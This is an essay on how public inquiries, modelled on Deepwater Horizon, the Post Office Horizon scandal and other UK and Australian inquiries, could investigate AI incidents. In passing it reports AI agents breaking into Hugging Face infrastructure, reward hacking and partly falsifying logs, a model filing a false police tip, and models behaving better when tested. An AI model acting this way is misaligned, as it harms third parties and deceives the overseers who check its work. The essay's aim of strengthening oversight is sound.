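In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP. Eleven men died, and the leak became the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama set up a national commission to find the root causes, but the Senate refused to give it the power to compel evidence. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, complained repeatedly that he had to rely on the oil companies' goodwill, according to Common Dreams' *BP Had Little Defense Against a Disaster, Federal Investigation Says* (2010).

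Bartlit was a trial lawyer who had worked on an earlier investigation of Piper Alpha. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling lists only eight others on his team in its acknowledgements: two deputies, four more lawyers, a paralegal and an assistant. The team relied heavily on the commission's engineering adviser, Richard Sears, who had spent 33 years at Shell, and hired outside experts. The companies also helped a good deal. Members of BP's well team met the lawyers repeatedly, and BP gave them access to documents behind its own investigation.

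The most important technical question was about cement. Halliburton, the contractor whose cement was supposed to seal the well, supplied materials for testing, and Chevron, a competitor of BP's, tested them and provided a group of specialists. In October the lawyers sent the commissioners their conclusions, based on the tests and on documents that Halliburton had later supplied (Bartlit, Grimsley and Sankar, *Letter to members of National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, 2010). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon explosion showed faulty cement, panel says* (2010), Halliburton had kept using a mixture that tests had shown to be unstable, and both it and BP had information about the problems.

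Bartlit's team established that the cement had failed, that BP's supervisors on the rig had misread a pressure test that clearly showed a leak, and that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout. Those findings were enough to identify the bad decisions and who had made them, even though the team never established exactly why the cement failed and thought that nobody might ever know.

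This is encouraging, but the companies had unusual reasons to cooperate. Other federal investigators could compel evidence about the same blowout, and each company had an interest in showing that the others were more at fault. A developer that trains, tests and runs its own agents has no contractor to blame. A competitor couldn't play Chevron's role either, because no AI company would give a rival its model's weights to test.

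### The Post Office's accounting software

The Horizon inquiry is the closest of the three to an AI case because the failure was in software. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied the Horizon system that Post Office branches used for their accounts. The software made money appear to be missing when it was not, and the authorities wrongly prosecuted about 1,000 people, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

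Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* counts 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is a retired judge, and the Post Office's *Horizon IT Public Inquiry* lists counsel, solicitors, assessors and a secretariat among his staff. He also appointed Charles Cipione, an American consultant with over thirty years of experience in information technology, as an independent expert on the early years of the software.

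Cipione had to teach the inquiry and the public how such systems work, so the first part of his report explains computing from the level of a pocket calculator upwards. He also had to find patterns in the problems that users had experienced. He and his team had about three and a half months.

Cipione (2022), in *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione*, acknowledges gaps in the evidence he examined. He worked from documents and data, almost all from Fujitsu, that covered only 1996 to 2000, although later versions of Horizon remained in use for more than twenty years. The error tickets came from the third level of technical support. The two lower levels had already filtered out many complaints, and he did not have their records, so he could not say how often a given fault had occurred. He could send questions through the inquiry, but the answers usually led to more questions, and he eventually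 ran out of time.

He also had far too much to read. At the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *17 November 2022* (2022) hearing, he confirmed that he had received about 73,000 error tickets. His team used a machine-learning tool to group them by theme, then read the ones that looked relevant. He read all the management reports and the 656 "known error logs" he received, but Fujitsu no longer had some other logs because they had been deleted.

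Even so, he reached clear conclusions without needing to read the program's code. He found that branch accounts had repeatedly failed to balance, for various reasons, and told the inquiry that the integrity of the data used to prosecute people "would be suspect". Computer Weekly reported his concern that Fujitsu and the Post Office had agreed to launch the system nationally before fixing a known accounting fault.

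But the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry did not have to prove from scratch that the software was faulty. Its *Terms of reference* told Sir Wyn Williams to draw on the findings of a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, who had examined Horizon in detail in 2019 with help from an expert on each side. No court has done the same for an AI agent. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) shows that, even with this advantage, he was still months from publishing the volumes on how Horizon was built and run.

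### What carries over to AI

An AI inquiry could follow much the same method. A few good lawyers with a strong technical adviser could compare what a company knew with what it did, and pay for a few tests on the most important points. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June raises the same kind of question as Halliburton's cement tests. Commissioners would need to understand what the alert meant, which does not require knowing how to train a model.

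Explaining why the model acted as it did is harder. If a program like Horizon miscalculates a balance, an engineer can often find the faulty instruction, reproduce the error, and show that correcting the instruction removes it. A language model has no such instruction, because training produces the model by adjusting billions of numbers slightly in response to an enormous number of examples and rewards. There is no settled method for tracing one act back to the training that caused it.

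OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the company identified four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the attack, including reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating) and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. These patterns describe what the models tended to do. The training tasks that had rewarded cheating may explain why they did it, but that explanation still needs to be tested.

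In a proper test, OpenAI would take a copy of the model saved before the suspect training, retrain it without the tasks that rewarded cheating, and measure how often the old and new versions attacked infrastructure. A large difference would be good evidence that those tasks contributed to the attacks. But retraining could be extremely expensive, and removing a few tasks would change little if others had taught the same habit. Like any rerun, the test would measure a tendency and could not explain why a single agent acted as it did.

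Investigators could get weaker evidence more cheaply by testing copies of the model that the developer saved during training. If the tendency to attack infrastructure rose sharply between two copies, investigators would know which period of training to examine. A commission should therefore ask for these copies early, before the developer deletes them to save space. Researchers can also estimate which training examples most influenced an answer and study a model's internal activity, but a company's lawyers could find respectable experts to dispute any result.

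An AI inquiry might end up with a finding like Bartlit's, in which the immediate failure and the bad decisions are clear but the exact mechanism is not. That would be enough to hold managers responsible, but a weaker basis for recommending changes to training, because nobody could be sure they would work.

### Who counts as independent?

Sears had spent his career in the oil industry, but his company, Shell, had not drilled the well that blew out. The oil industry is old and large, with many retired engineers, academics and contractors who know the work and are not tied to any one company. Only a few companies train frontier models, and most people with direct experience of training them are current or former employees of those companies, or shareholders in them. Outsiders often depend on the companies for access, as METR did when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

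The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a company controls the experts. In 2003 Jason Coyne, a digital forensics specialist acting as a joint expert in a court case, examined data from one branch and found errors. The Post Office dismissed his findings, according to Mitra's *A spotlight on... the Post Office Horizon Scandal*. The findings were correct, but Coyne was working alone and had examined only that branch.

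Years later the Post Office agreed to a review by Second Sight, a forensic investigation firm. A planning document said the firm would "study and selectively test" Horizon to look for bugs. But Ian Henderson of Second Sight told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that he had understood this to mean examining the system's inputs and outputs, without a technical review of the code. A reader of the plan might have believed that the firm was checking the software itself.

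The Post Office relied on Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, in criminal cases. Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, quotes an email in which a Post Office lawyer called him "our Horizon expert" and told him to discuss the defence expert's concerns so that he could "deal with it and rebut it". Independent experts are supposed to help the court, even when their evidence hurts the side paying them. An inquiry that relied on an AI company's engineers to interpret its logs would risk the same mistake, however honest the engineers were.

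Banning anyone with industry experience would leave a commission with almost nobody who understood the evidence. A more practical rule would require experts to declare shares, past employment, research funding and free access to models, and would exclude those with a tie to the company under investigation. A former Google DeepMind researcher could then examine OpenAI, though rival companies also have an interest in the outcome.

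### South Australia's royal commission

Australia already has a royal commission on AI, and one of its members is a leading researcher. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced it in August 2026 after a trip to the United States, where he met OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple. The state's opposition leader dismissed it as an expensive headline, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). The commissioners started work on 1 October.

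The table draws on the Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) and on Information Age.

| Commissioner | Experience | Ties to the technology industry |
|---|---|---|
| Iain Ross, chair | Former Federal Court judge; led the national workplace tribunal for over a decade; sits on the central bank's monetary policy board | None in the published biographies |
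| Kate Pounder | Co-founded an economics consultancy; has led or advised government reviews on innovation and cyber security | First chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body; has worked with OpenAI |
| Christopher Manning | Professor of machine learning at Stanford University; directed its AI laboratory from 2018 to 2025 | Partner in AIX Ventures, an investment firm; on the technical staff of Moonlake AI |

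This is a strong panel for advising on policy, which is its job. It will consider how AI could raise productivity, how it will affect jobs, how schools and universities should adapt, what rules the state needs, and how public services, including hospitals, should use the technology. The Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence* says the commission is meant to propose solutions and will not examine past events from a legal perspective. The commission will gather evidence mainly through public submissions, surveys, community forums and meetings with industry. The government expects it to cost up to A$3 million and wants the final report by 1 July 2027.

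Australia's first royal commission on AI has a machine-learning professor who could explain an agent's log, but its terms of reference exclude subjects that are mainly the federal government's responsibility. Mondaq lists national security, cyber security, financial stability, critical national infrastructure and copyright among the exclusions. It notes that data centres are also missing from the terms, although the state had earlier promised to consider AI infrastructure. The commission therefore probably has no mandate to investigate the Medicare breach, which became public a week before the commission began, or to request an agent's log.

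If a government asked this panel to investigate OpenAI, its members' outside work would matter much more. The department's biography of Pounder gives no details of her work with OpenAI, and South Australia has signed an agreement with the company to explore research, training and investment. Neither fact suggests misconduct, but the families of people harmed by an AI system might reasonably object to a commissioner who had worked with its developer, and a state that hoped for investment from OpenAI might be tempted to write lenient terms of reference.

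### The cost of looking at everything

South Australia's whole A$3 million budget would pay for about four days of OpenAI's search of its records for past incidents. That search costs more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day and uses around 7,000 specialised chips (GPUs), Information Age reported.

The figures come to roughly US$3 per chip per hour, so most of the bill is probably for computing time. OpenAI needs so much computing time because it is searching billions of runs for unnoticed incidents.

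An inquiry would normally start with a known event. For the Medicare breach, it would know the date, the website and the agent's assignment. The records of that run and of the Medicare server might be large, but they would be a tiny fraction of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching. Even METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack used only about US$400,000 worth of AI models, which is less than OpenAI's search costs in a day and about a fifth of the South Australian budget.

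Even a targeted inquiry might have to deal with the full archive if it wanted to verify Jason Kwon's statement that OpenAI had found no further incidents on Australian websites, because a random sample would not be enough. If its staff checked 3,000 random runs and found nothing, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 contained an incident. Among a billion runs, almost a million could still contain one.

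It would be better to test the search. The commission could take 50 runs that investigators already knew contained break-ins, mix them unmarked into a large batch, and count how many OpenAI's system found. If it found 45, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar incidents. It might miss far more incidents of an unfamiliar kind, but commissioners would still have an estimate to compare with the company's assurance. The test would take a small fraction of the work needed to repeat the search.

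### Where a commission could get help

Government AI safety institutes are the most obvious source of staff for an inquiry. Australia's institute should gain experience from the model checks the government plans to assign it. But if an institute had tested the model and missed the danger, the inquiry would have to examine the institute too. Its staff, like METR's, might also hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation they would need again. Another country's institute would be less likely to be under examination, but its staff might be just as reluctant to criticise the company.

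An inquiry could handle disputes about interpretation with a method that Australian courts often use. Experts for each side meet without the lawyers, write down where they agree and disagree, and then give evidence together, so that the judge can put the same question to all of them. Ross will know the practice from the Federal Court. In the Hugging Face case, experts would probably have agreed on what the agents did but disagreed about whether the agents were mainly looking for answers or for information about the grader. The experts might then have agreed to settle this by reading a random sample of logs themselves, instead of relying on an AI model's labels.

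This only works if every expert can see the same material. Otherwise, a company's expert could win an argument by citing internal data the others had never seen. The chair should rely only on claims that the other experts have been able to check.

The commission would probably have to test the model on the company's premises, because a stolen copy of a dangerous model could do great harm. The commission's experts would write the tests and keep them secret until the day, and the company's engineers would run them while the experts watched. The experts would first need to confirm that they had the right model. One way is to calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and compare it with one recorded at the time of the incident. If the company had not recorded one, the experts would have to rely on other records of which version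 it had used.

The model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better than usual. Experts could make the test resemble the original task as closely as possible, but they should still give more weight to misbehaviour in a test than to good behaviour.

Finally, commissioners could use AI to read the evidence. Cipione used software only to find documents, which he then read and interpreted himself. The METR and Redwood researchers also asked a model to judge the agents' motives, which is much riskier, especially because the same model had taken part in the attack. An inquiry could run a model from a different developer on computers the inquiry controlled, and have people check a sample of the documents the model had marked as irrelevant to see whether it had missed anything.

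All these remedies need capable people to carry them out. When the Australian government announced its planned AI regulator in November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called for clear capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked in the society's publication, Information Age, "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?" The society would benefit from rules that favoured qualified technology professionals, but the question is fair. One way to answer it would be to give candidates agent logs with some entries missing and others faked, and see what they noticed.

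The lawyers would need some training too, because they decide which documents to request. Cipione received his first instructions in June 2022, a year after the Horizon inquiry gained its power to compel evidence, and he worked mainly from what its lawyers had already asked Fujitsu to provide. In an AI case, a lawyer who did not know that developers save copies of a model during training would be unlikely to ask for them, and the copies might be gone by the time an expert arrived.

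## Would the findings arrive in time to matter?

British public inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average to report, according to *Public inquiries*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Recent ones have been slower. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) gives an average of nearly five years for statutory inquiries (those that can compel evidence) that had reported in the previous five years. The shortest inquiry in the Institute's data took 45 days, and the longest, into the deaths of children in Northern Ireland's hospitals, took 13 years and three months.

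These averages leave out inquiries that are still running, some of which are very long. *Public inquiries*, a separate report for the same think tank (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), notes that the government announced the Covid-19 inquiry in May 2021 and that its final report is not expected before 2027.

Much of an inquiry's time passes before anyone gives evidence in public. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first hearing, partly because it could not agree with the Metropolitan Police about what to disclose. In December 2025 the government announced an inquiry into a mental health trust in the north of England, but the inquiry still had no chair by September 2026. Near the end, an inquiry sends warning letters to people it may criticise, which causes another delay because recipients often ask for more time while their lawyers draft replies. A large AI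 company could delay an inquiry in the same way, because it would have many lawyers and little reason to reply quickly.

Long inquiries are also expensive. McKee and colleagues put the average cost at £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 and £69.4 million in the following ten years. About a third of the money goes on legal staff. But a short inquiry can be cheap. In a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office gave published costs for inquiries since 2005, the lowest of which was £0.2 million.

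After an inquiry reports, people must wait for the government's response, which the *Inquiries Act 2005* does not require, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*. The British government took almost six months to respond to the final Grenfell report. In September 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended ways to speed up inquiries. The government's response was due within two months, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations* (2024), but it took nearly five.

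### How many models is that?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of how capable models are. In 2026 it found that the lead on this index had changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

South Australia has planned a nine-month royal commission on AI. That is about 39 weeks, or between five and six times the median spell of seven weeks. The table makes the same comparison for other inquiries, assuming the pace Epoch measured holds. Developers could pause or governments could slow releases, but the pace could also speed up.

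| Inquiry | Length | Median spells at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest since 1990 (the Hammond inquiry) | 45 days | Just under 1 |
| A nine-month inquiry | 39 weeks | 5 to 6 |
| Robodebt royal commission | 46 weeks | 6 to 7 |
| Average since 1990 | Just over 3 years | About 22 |
| Average for recent statutory inquiries | Nearly 5 years | About 37 |

The Hammond inquiry is a weak model for an AI case because it examined a British minister's part in a passport application and had no power to compel anyone to give evidence.

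The comparison also makes inquiries look slower than they are, because a model does not disappear when it loses the lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and the model was due to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, 25 weeks later, which is more than three times the median time in the lead. A model may also remain in other products or in the developer's storage after it leaves ChatGPT. But a nine-month inquiry that opened on the day of GPT-5.5's release would have reported about three months after the model was due to leave ChatGPT.

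### Four delays, only one of them the inquiry's own

The wait for findings includes the time before an inquiry starts, when somebody has to notice the incident, somebody has to tell the people affected, and a government has to decide to investigate.

A small incident in Philadelphia gives unusually exact figures for the first two delays. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). On the police form, it claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything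 destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The site marked the AI model's false homicide tip as spam, so detectives never saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes a police statement that called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the automated test only when it found the tip, so the same process could have sent false information elsewhere for more than two months.

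A serious incident could go unnoticed for as long as the tip in the spam folder, which was itself too minor for a public inquiry. The table shows what would follow if one did. It assumes that ministers then take 91 days to set up an inquiry, which takes nine months to report. The 91 days is close to the 89 days between the Australian election of May 2022 and the start of the Robodebt commission.

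| Delay | Days | Running total | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 72 | 72 | The developer, with better monitoring |
| Detection to notification | 9 | 81 | The developer, or lawmakers who set a deadline |
| Notification to the start of the inquiry | 91 | 172 | Ministers |
| Start of the inquiry to findings | 273 | 445 | Mainly the inquiry |

The findings would arrive about 64 weeks after the incident, roughly nine times as long as the median spell at the top. If OpenAI released a model on the day of the incident and kept it in ChatGPT for as long as GPT-5.5, it would remove the model during the inquiry's first week.

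An inquiry can directly shorten only the last delay. It can recommend changes that would shorten the first two in future incidents, but governments can make those changes without an inquiry. On 9 October, two days after Anthropic told the Philadelphia police, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. Such a rule would have shortened the delay by at most nine days in Philadelphia, and by more in Australia's Medicare case.

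Detection is harder to speed up by law because it depends on companies monitoring their agents and keeping searchable records. After Anthropic models reached the open internet during security tests, the company searched 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Anthropic had routinely deleted old transcripts, it could not have found those incidents later in its own records.

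The third delay is the easiest for a government to cut. It could draft standard terms of reference for an AI incident in advance, and keep a list of possible chairs and experts who had already declared their interests. But ministers do not always want to be quick. Lord Faulks, who has chaired inquiries, described them as a way of "kicking into touch" an issue that is uncomfortable for the government (Hansard's *Public Inquiries* (2025)). A minister who had promoted an AI company's products in public services might welcome a slow start.

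### What a late report could still be good for

Suppose an inquiry finds, 64 weeks after an attack, that a model tended to break into other computers when it believed a task was impossible. If the developer has since replaced that model, the finding may be little help in deciding whether the current one is safe. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face breach suggested that behaviour can change greatly even without retraining, so nobody could safely assume that a successor would behave the same way.

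A public inquiry is the wrong way to answer urgent technical questions. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their accounts of the breach about six weeks after it ended. Most governments could not appoint a chair that quickly. The accounts had gaps that an inquiry could fill, but other companies could act on the reports while similar agents were still in use.

Evidence is also lost over time, and some of the best tests need an old transcript and a working copy of the model that wrote it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it attacked a real system. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real and ran the model again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This was useful evidence that its mistaken belief did not fully explain its behaviour.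 An inquiry could not repeat the test if the company had already deleted the transcript or the model.

But the case for giving up on inquiries is weaker than the seven-week figure suggests. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Philadelphia, in October 2025, nine months before the model sent the tip. The company was still using it for automated work in late September 2026. A nine-month inquiry opened on the day of the model's release would have reported while Anthropic was still using it. Companies have good reasons to keep older, cheaper models for routine jobs, and people may watch those jobs least.

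Faults can also pass from one model to the next. If a developer reuses a training task that rewards cheating, the next model may learn to cheat too. An inquiry that identified the task would have found something worth fixing, even if the original model was no longer in use.

Management failures can last much longer than any model. The House of Lords committee heard that if the health service had acted on a 2001 report into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, patients might have been less likely to die in Mid Staffordshire, the subject of another inquiry twelve years later. Staff, equipment and treatments must have changed a lot in that time. If OpenAI has not changed how it handles alerts like the one its staff dismissed in June, a finding about that decision will still be relevant several models later.

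People who were harmed have reasons to want the facts even when it is too late to fix the system. The Post Office inquiry's expert reported long after his findings could have helped repair the software, but they still mattered to people who had been wrongly convicted.

A late report can also shape the law, but only if lawmakers have not already finished. Lord Cullen reported more than two years after the Piper Alpha explosion, and the safety cases he recommended still became a legal requirement. After the Grenfell fire in June 2017, the government commissioned a separate review of building regulations by Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, who finished within a year. Parliament passed the resulting Building Safety Act in 2022, more than two years before the Grenfell inquiry's final report. The inquiry still led to further reforms, but its final report came too late to shape the main law.

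For an AI inquiry, reporting before a law is passed may matter more than reporting before the next model is released. An Australian inquiry that began at the end of 2026 and took nine months could report while politicians were still debating the AI bill planned for 2027. If it took five years, it would be reviewing how the law had worked.

### Four ways to get findings sooner

#### Interim reports

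The Infected Blood Inquiry examined how British patients caught HIV and hepatitis from contaminated blood products. In July 2022 its chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, issued an interim report recommending payments of at least £100,000 to infected people and bereaved partners. The government agreed within three weeks and paid most of them by the end of October. The main report did not appear until May 2024, and in June 2026 MPs were still hearing evidence for the House of Commons' *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry* (2026).

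The early recommendation succeeded because it was simple and did not depend on facts still in dispute. An AI inquiry could recommend basic precautions in the same way. Within three months, even if it did not yet know why the agent misbehaved, it might recommend that developers have someone independent confirm that a test environment is offline before they put an agent in it.

Early findings about motive or concealment would be riskier. If an inquiry had published an interim report based on the first batch of logs in the Hugging Face case, it might have endorsed a record that agents had partly falsified, and a company's lawyers would have cited the report for years.

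#### Preservation orders

The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse gained its statutory powers in March 2015. Within months, its chair had told a wide range of institutions to stop destroying records that might be relevant. This took little effort and protected evidence the inquiry would not examine for years, but it came too late for some files. The Home Office had already acknowledged in 2014 that it could not find 114 potentially relevant files.

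Recent evidence can also be lost for ordinary reasons. Rishi Sunak, who was finance minister during the pandemic, told the Covid-19 inquiry in December 2023 that he no longer had his WhatsApp messages from the period because he had changed phones several times.

British law makes it an offence to destroy a document that an inquiry would probably want, but only "during the course of an inquiry". In the example above, that protection would begin on day 172. A company that deleted its agent logs on a normal schedule in the first five months would not have committed this offence, nor would a victim that deleted its own records. A better law would let a regulator or minister order preservation as soon as a company reported an incident, without waiting for a decision about an inquiry. The order should cover the model's weights, the copies saved during training, the agent logs and the relevant staff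 messages. Philadelphia's police still had the false tip in their website's records after 81 days, but some victims would not keep records that long, so victims should get a preservation order too.

An order to keep files would, like other orders, be hard to enforce against a company abroad. But the company would have fewer reasons to refuse, because keeping files is much less expensive than handing them over and carries much less legal risk.

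#### Narrow terms of reference

The Litvinenko Inquiry examined a single death, that of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer who was poisoned in London and died in November 2006. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) dates the inquiry from July 2014 to January 2016, about 18 months. That was fast for a statutory inquiry, even though the Institute for Government estimates that setting it up took a third of that time. But the inquiry began more than seven years after Litvinenko died, so his widow waited more than nine years for the findings.

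Narrow terms of reference can also exclude the cause of a failure. The METR and Redwood review, for instance, left out the message boards from May. An AI inquiry could save time by investigating one incident, but its terms should let it trace the causes as far back as the evidence leads.

A deadline may help too. The Lords committee wanted ministers to consider setting one for each inquiry, with chairs needing permission to extend it. The government accepted the idea for some inquiries but warned that nobody can accurately estimate an inquiry's length before seeing the evidence. Even the Robodebt commission, originally due to report in April 2023, finished in July. A government should therefore probably set the deadline a few months before it needs the findings.

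#### Separate phases

The Grenfell inquiry worked in two phases. The first covered the night of the fire and reported in October 2019, 28 months later. The second covered the decisions that had made the building dangerous and took almost five more years. Splitting the work gave fire services early recommendations about evacuating tall buildings, but families waited until September 2024 for the inquiry's findings on the companies and officials responsible.

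The government dealt with the most obvious danger before either phase's report was published, banning combustible cladding on new tall residential buildings in December 2018.

An AI inquiry could also start with what happened, since agent logs and the victim's server records might establish most of it in a few months. But in the first phase it should also check whether the conditions that led to the failure still exist. If the developer is training its next model on the same tasks, or running tests with the same network settings, people need to know before the inquiry works out who approved those tasks or settings.

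## How would secrecy, lawsuits and prosecutions limit an inquiry?

Even a fast inquiry could not publish everything it found. The log of an AI agent that broke into a computer may contain working instructions for repeating the break-in. Witnesses would also know that police and plaintiffs' lawyers would want the same records.

### Closed hearings and trade secrets

In Britain, the *Inquiries Act 2005* allows the chair to make a restriction order and the minister to issue a restriction notice. Either can close a hearing or keep all or part of a document from publication. They may do this if another law requires it, if it would help the inquiry do its work, or if the public interest makes it necessary. They must consider the risk of harm, including harm to national security and harm from releasing commercially sensitive information.

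The chair can't cancel a minister's notice. This is a weakness in an AI case because a government that relied on a company's products might be too ready to accept that embarrassing evidence was commercially sensitive.

Restrictions can last indefinitely, and the High Court can fine or jail anyone who breaks one. The Infected Blood Inquiry used that threat in its *Restriction Order Pursuant to Section 19 of the Inquiries Act 2005* (2024) to keep its final report confidential until publication. Secrecy was common before the current law. Over a third of notable inquiries in the fifteen years before the *Inquiries Act 2005* restricted public access in some way, according to the Act's official notes. The Penrose inquiry into Equitable Life, a failed insurer, was wholly private.

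An Australian royal commission can also hear evidence in private and forbid its publication. Under the Act, anyone who publishes it anyway risks a fine or up to 12 months in prison. The Act has separate rules for intelligence information, but they apply only to certain commissions.

The two countries differ more on trade secrets. In Britain, a company normally has to hand over a commercially sensitive document, though its sensitivity may be a reason not to publish it. In Australia, an old protection allows a witness to refuse to disclose a "secret process of manufacture", even in private. An AI developer could argue that training is how it manufactures a model. If a court agreed, the commission could lose the records it most needed to explain the model's behaviour. The argument is far from certain to succeed, partly because the protection covers a "witness", and a company that receives a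 written demand for documents may not be one. Australia could avoid the dispute by amending the Act before it needs such an inquiry.

An inquiry could usually publish something useful about each of the main secrets in an AI case.

| Material | Risk of publishing it | What the inquiry could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| An unpatched vulnerability | Attackers could use it immediately | The details, after the owner has fixed it |
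| Model weights | Anyone could run the model, with its safeguards removed | The results of tests on the model |
| Safeguards | Users could learn to avoid them | Which safeguards were on and how often they failed |
| Training methods | Competitors could copy them | The kind of task that rewarded the behaviour |

When METR and Redwood reviewed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which details of its training to remove from the review. In a public inquiry, the company would have to ask the chair to remove them, and the chair could read the details and refuse.

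The Manchester Arena Inquiry shows what a chair can publish after hearing secret evidence. A suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert there in May 2017. The coroner, Sir John Saunders, decided that he could not investigate properly without intelligence that an inquest could not use, so the government set up a public inquiry and made him its chair. He heard evidence from officers of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, in closed hearings that excluded the victims' families and their lawyers.

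In March 2023 Saunders reported that MI5 had received two pieces of relevant intelligence in the months before the attack, that an officer had been too slow to write a report, and that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity that might have prevented the bombing. He did not reveal what the intelligence was.

He also rejected part of the account MI5 gave as an organisation, because it did not match what the officers told him. TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2025), a transcript of a committee of MPs, quotes Pete Weatherby, who supported several of the families, calling MI5's account "a false narrative". An AI inquiry should therefore question the engineers who handled an incident as well as the executive who speaks for the company.

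The families had to trust that Saunders had asked the right questions. But they learned more than Australians can from the published parts of their government's rapid review, which contain recommendations but no findings.

### Can a witness refuse to answer?

A British inquiry can't force people to incriminate themselves, but an Australian royal commission generally can. In return, the law protects them from having their answers used against them in civil or criminal cases. They regain the right to refuse once they are charged with a crime or a regulator starts proceedings for a penalty.

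The Australian rule gets more answers, but its protection is limited. It covers only the answer itself, so police may be able to use what a witness says to find other evidence. It also binds only Australian courts. If an engineer in San Francisco answered a commission's questions by video link, a plaintiff in California might try to use her words against her, so her lawyer would probably advise her to decline.

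The British rule threatened the second phase of the Grenfell inquiry as it was starting. Lawyers for people involved in the tower's refurbishment said their clients would probably refuse to answer any question about how they had done their jobs, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General gives undertaking to Grenfell Tower Inquiry on oral evidence*. Roofing Today's *Grenfell Inquiry Panel Recommends Request Over Self-Incrimination* (2020) lists the cladding subcontractor, the architects, the installers and the organisation that managed the tower among those seeking protection.

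The Grenfell Tower Inquiry asked the Attorney General, the British government's chief legal adviser, to promise that prosecutors would not use witnesses' answers against them. Suella Braverman, as Attorney General, agreed. The Attorney General's Office's *Factsheet on the Attorney General’s undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry* says that her promise covered what individuals said when they gave evidence in the first three parts of the inquiry's second phase. It did not cover documents or give anyone immunity, so prosecutors could still charge a witness using other evidence.

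The first undertaking did not protect companies. Several then said they would refuse to answer questions, so Braverman extended the undertaking to companies, according to the *Factsheet on the extension to Attorney General’s undertaking* from the Attorney General's Office. Prosecutors could no longer use a company's oral evidence against it, but they could still use its documents.

Survivors and bereaved families had objected at a hearing. They had waited more than two and a half years to hear from these witnesses, and many feared the promise would help the people responsible avoid prosecution. The survivors' group Grenfell United called Braverman's decision a "sad day", the BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire* reported.

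Their concern was reasonable, but without the undertaking the inquiry might have heard very little from the people who chose and fitted the cladding, and police would not have had those answers either. Police had still not charged anyone over the refurbishment when the inquiry published its final report in September 2024, so the undertaking's effect on a trial was unknown.

A British inquiry into an AI failure would probably need a similar promise. That promise might be less persuasive to an American engineer, because a British Attorney General can't bind prosecutors in the United States.

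New corporate offences could make witnesses more guarded. Under the "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering, a company's defence would depend on whether it had taken reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Suppose an engineer told a royal commission that her manager had refused her request to cut off an agent's internet access. An Australian court couldn't use that answer against her, but the Act would not stop prosecutors using it against her employer. The company's lawyers would have a strong reason to prepare her carefully, and she might worry about her job. The Act makes it an offence to dismiss someone for giving evidence, but Australia would struggle to enforce that against an employer in California.

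The offence could also improve the evidence. A company that expected to have to prove it took reasonable steps would have a reason to record its safety decisions as it made them.

### Should an inquiry blame anyone?

The same problem affects what companies write about their own failures. A frank incident report may explain what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. These details help other developers prevent the next incident, but Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. For example, OpenAI admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response to the Hugging Face attack.

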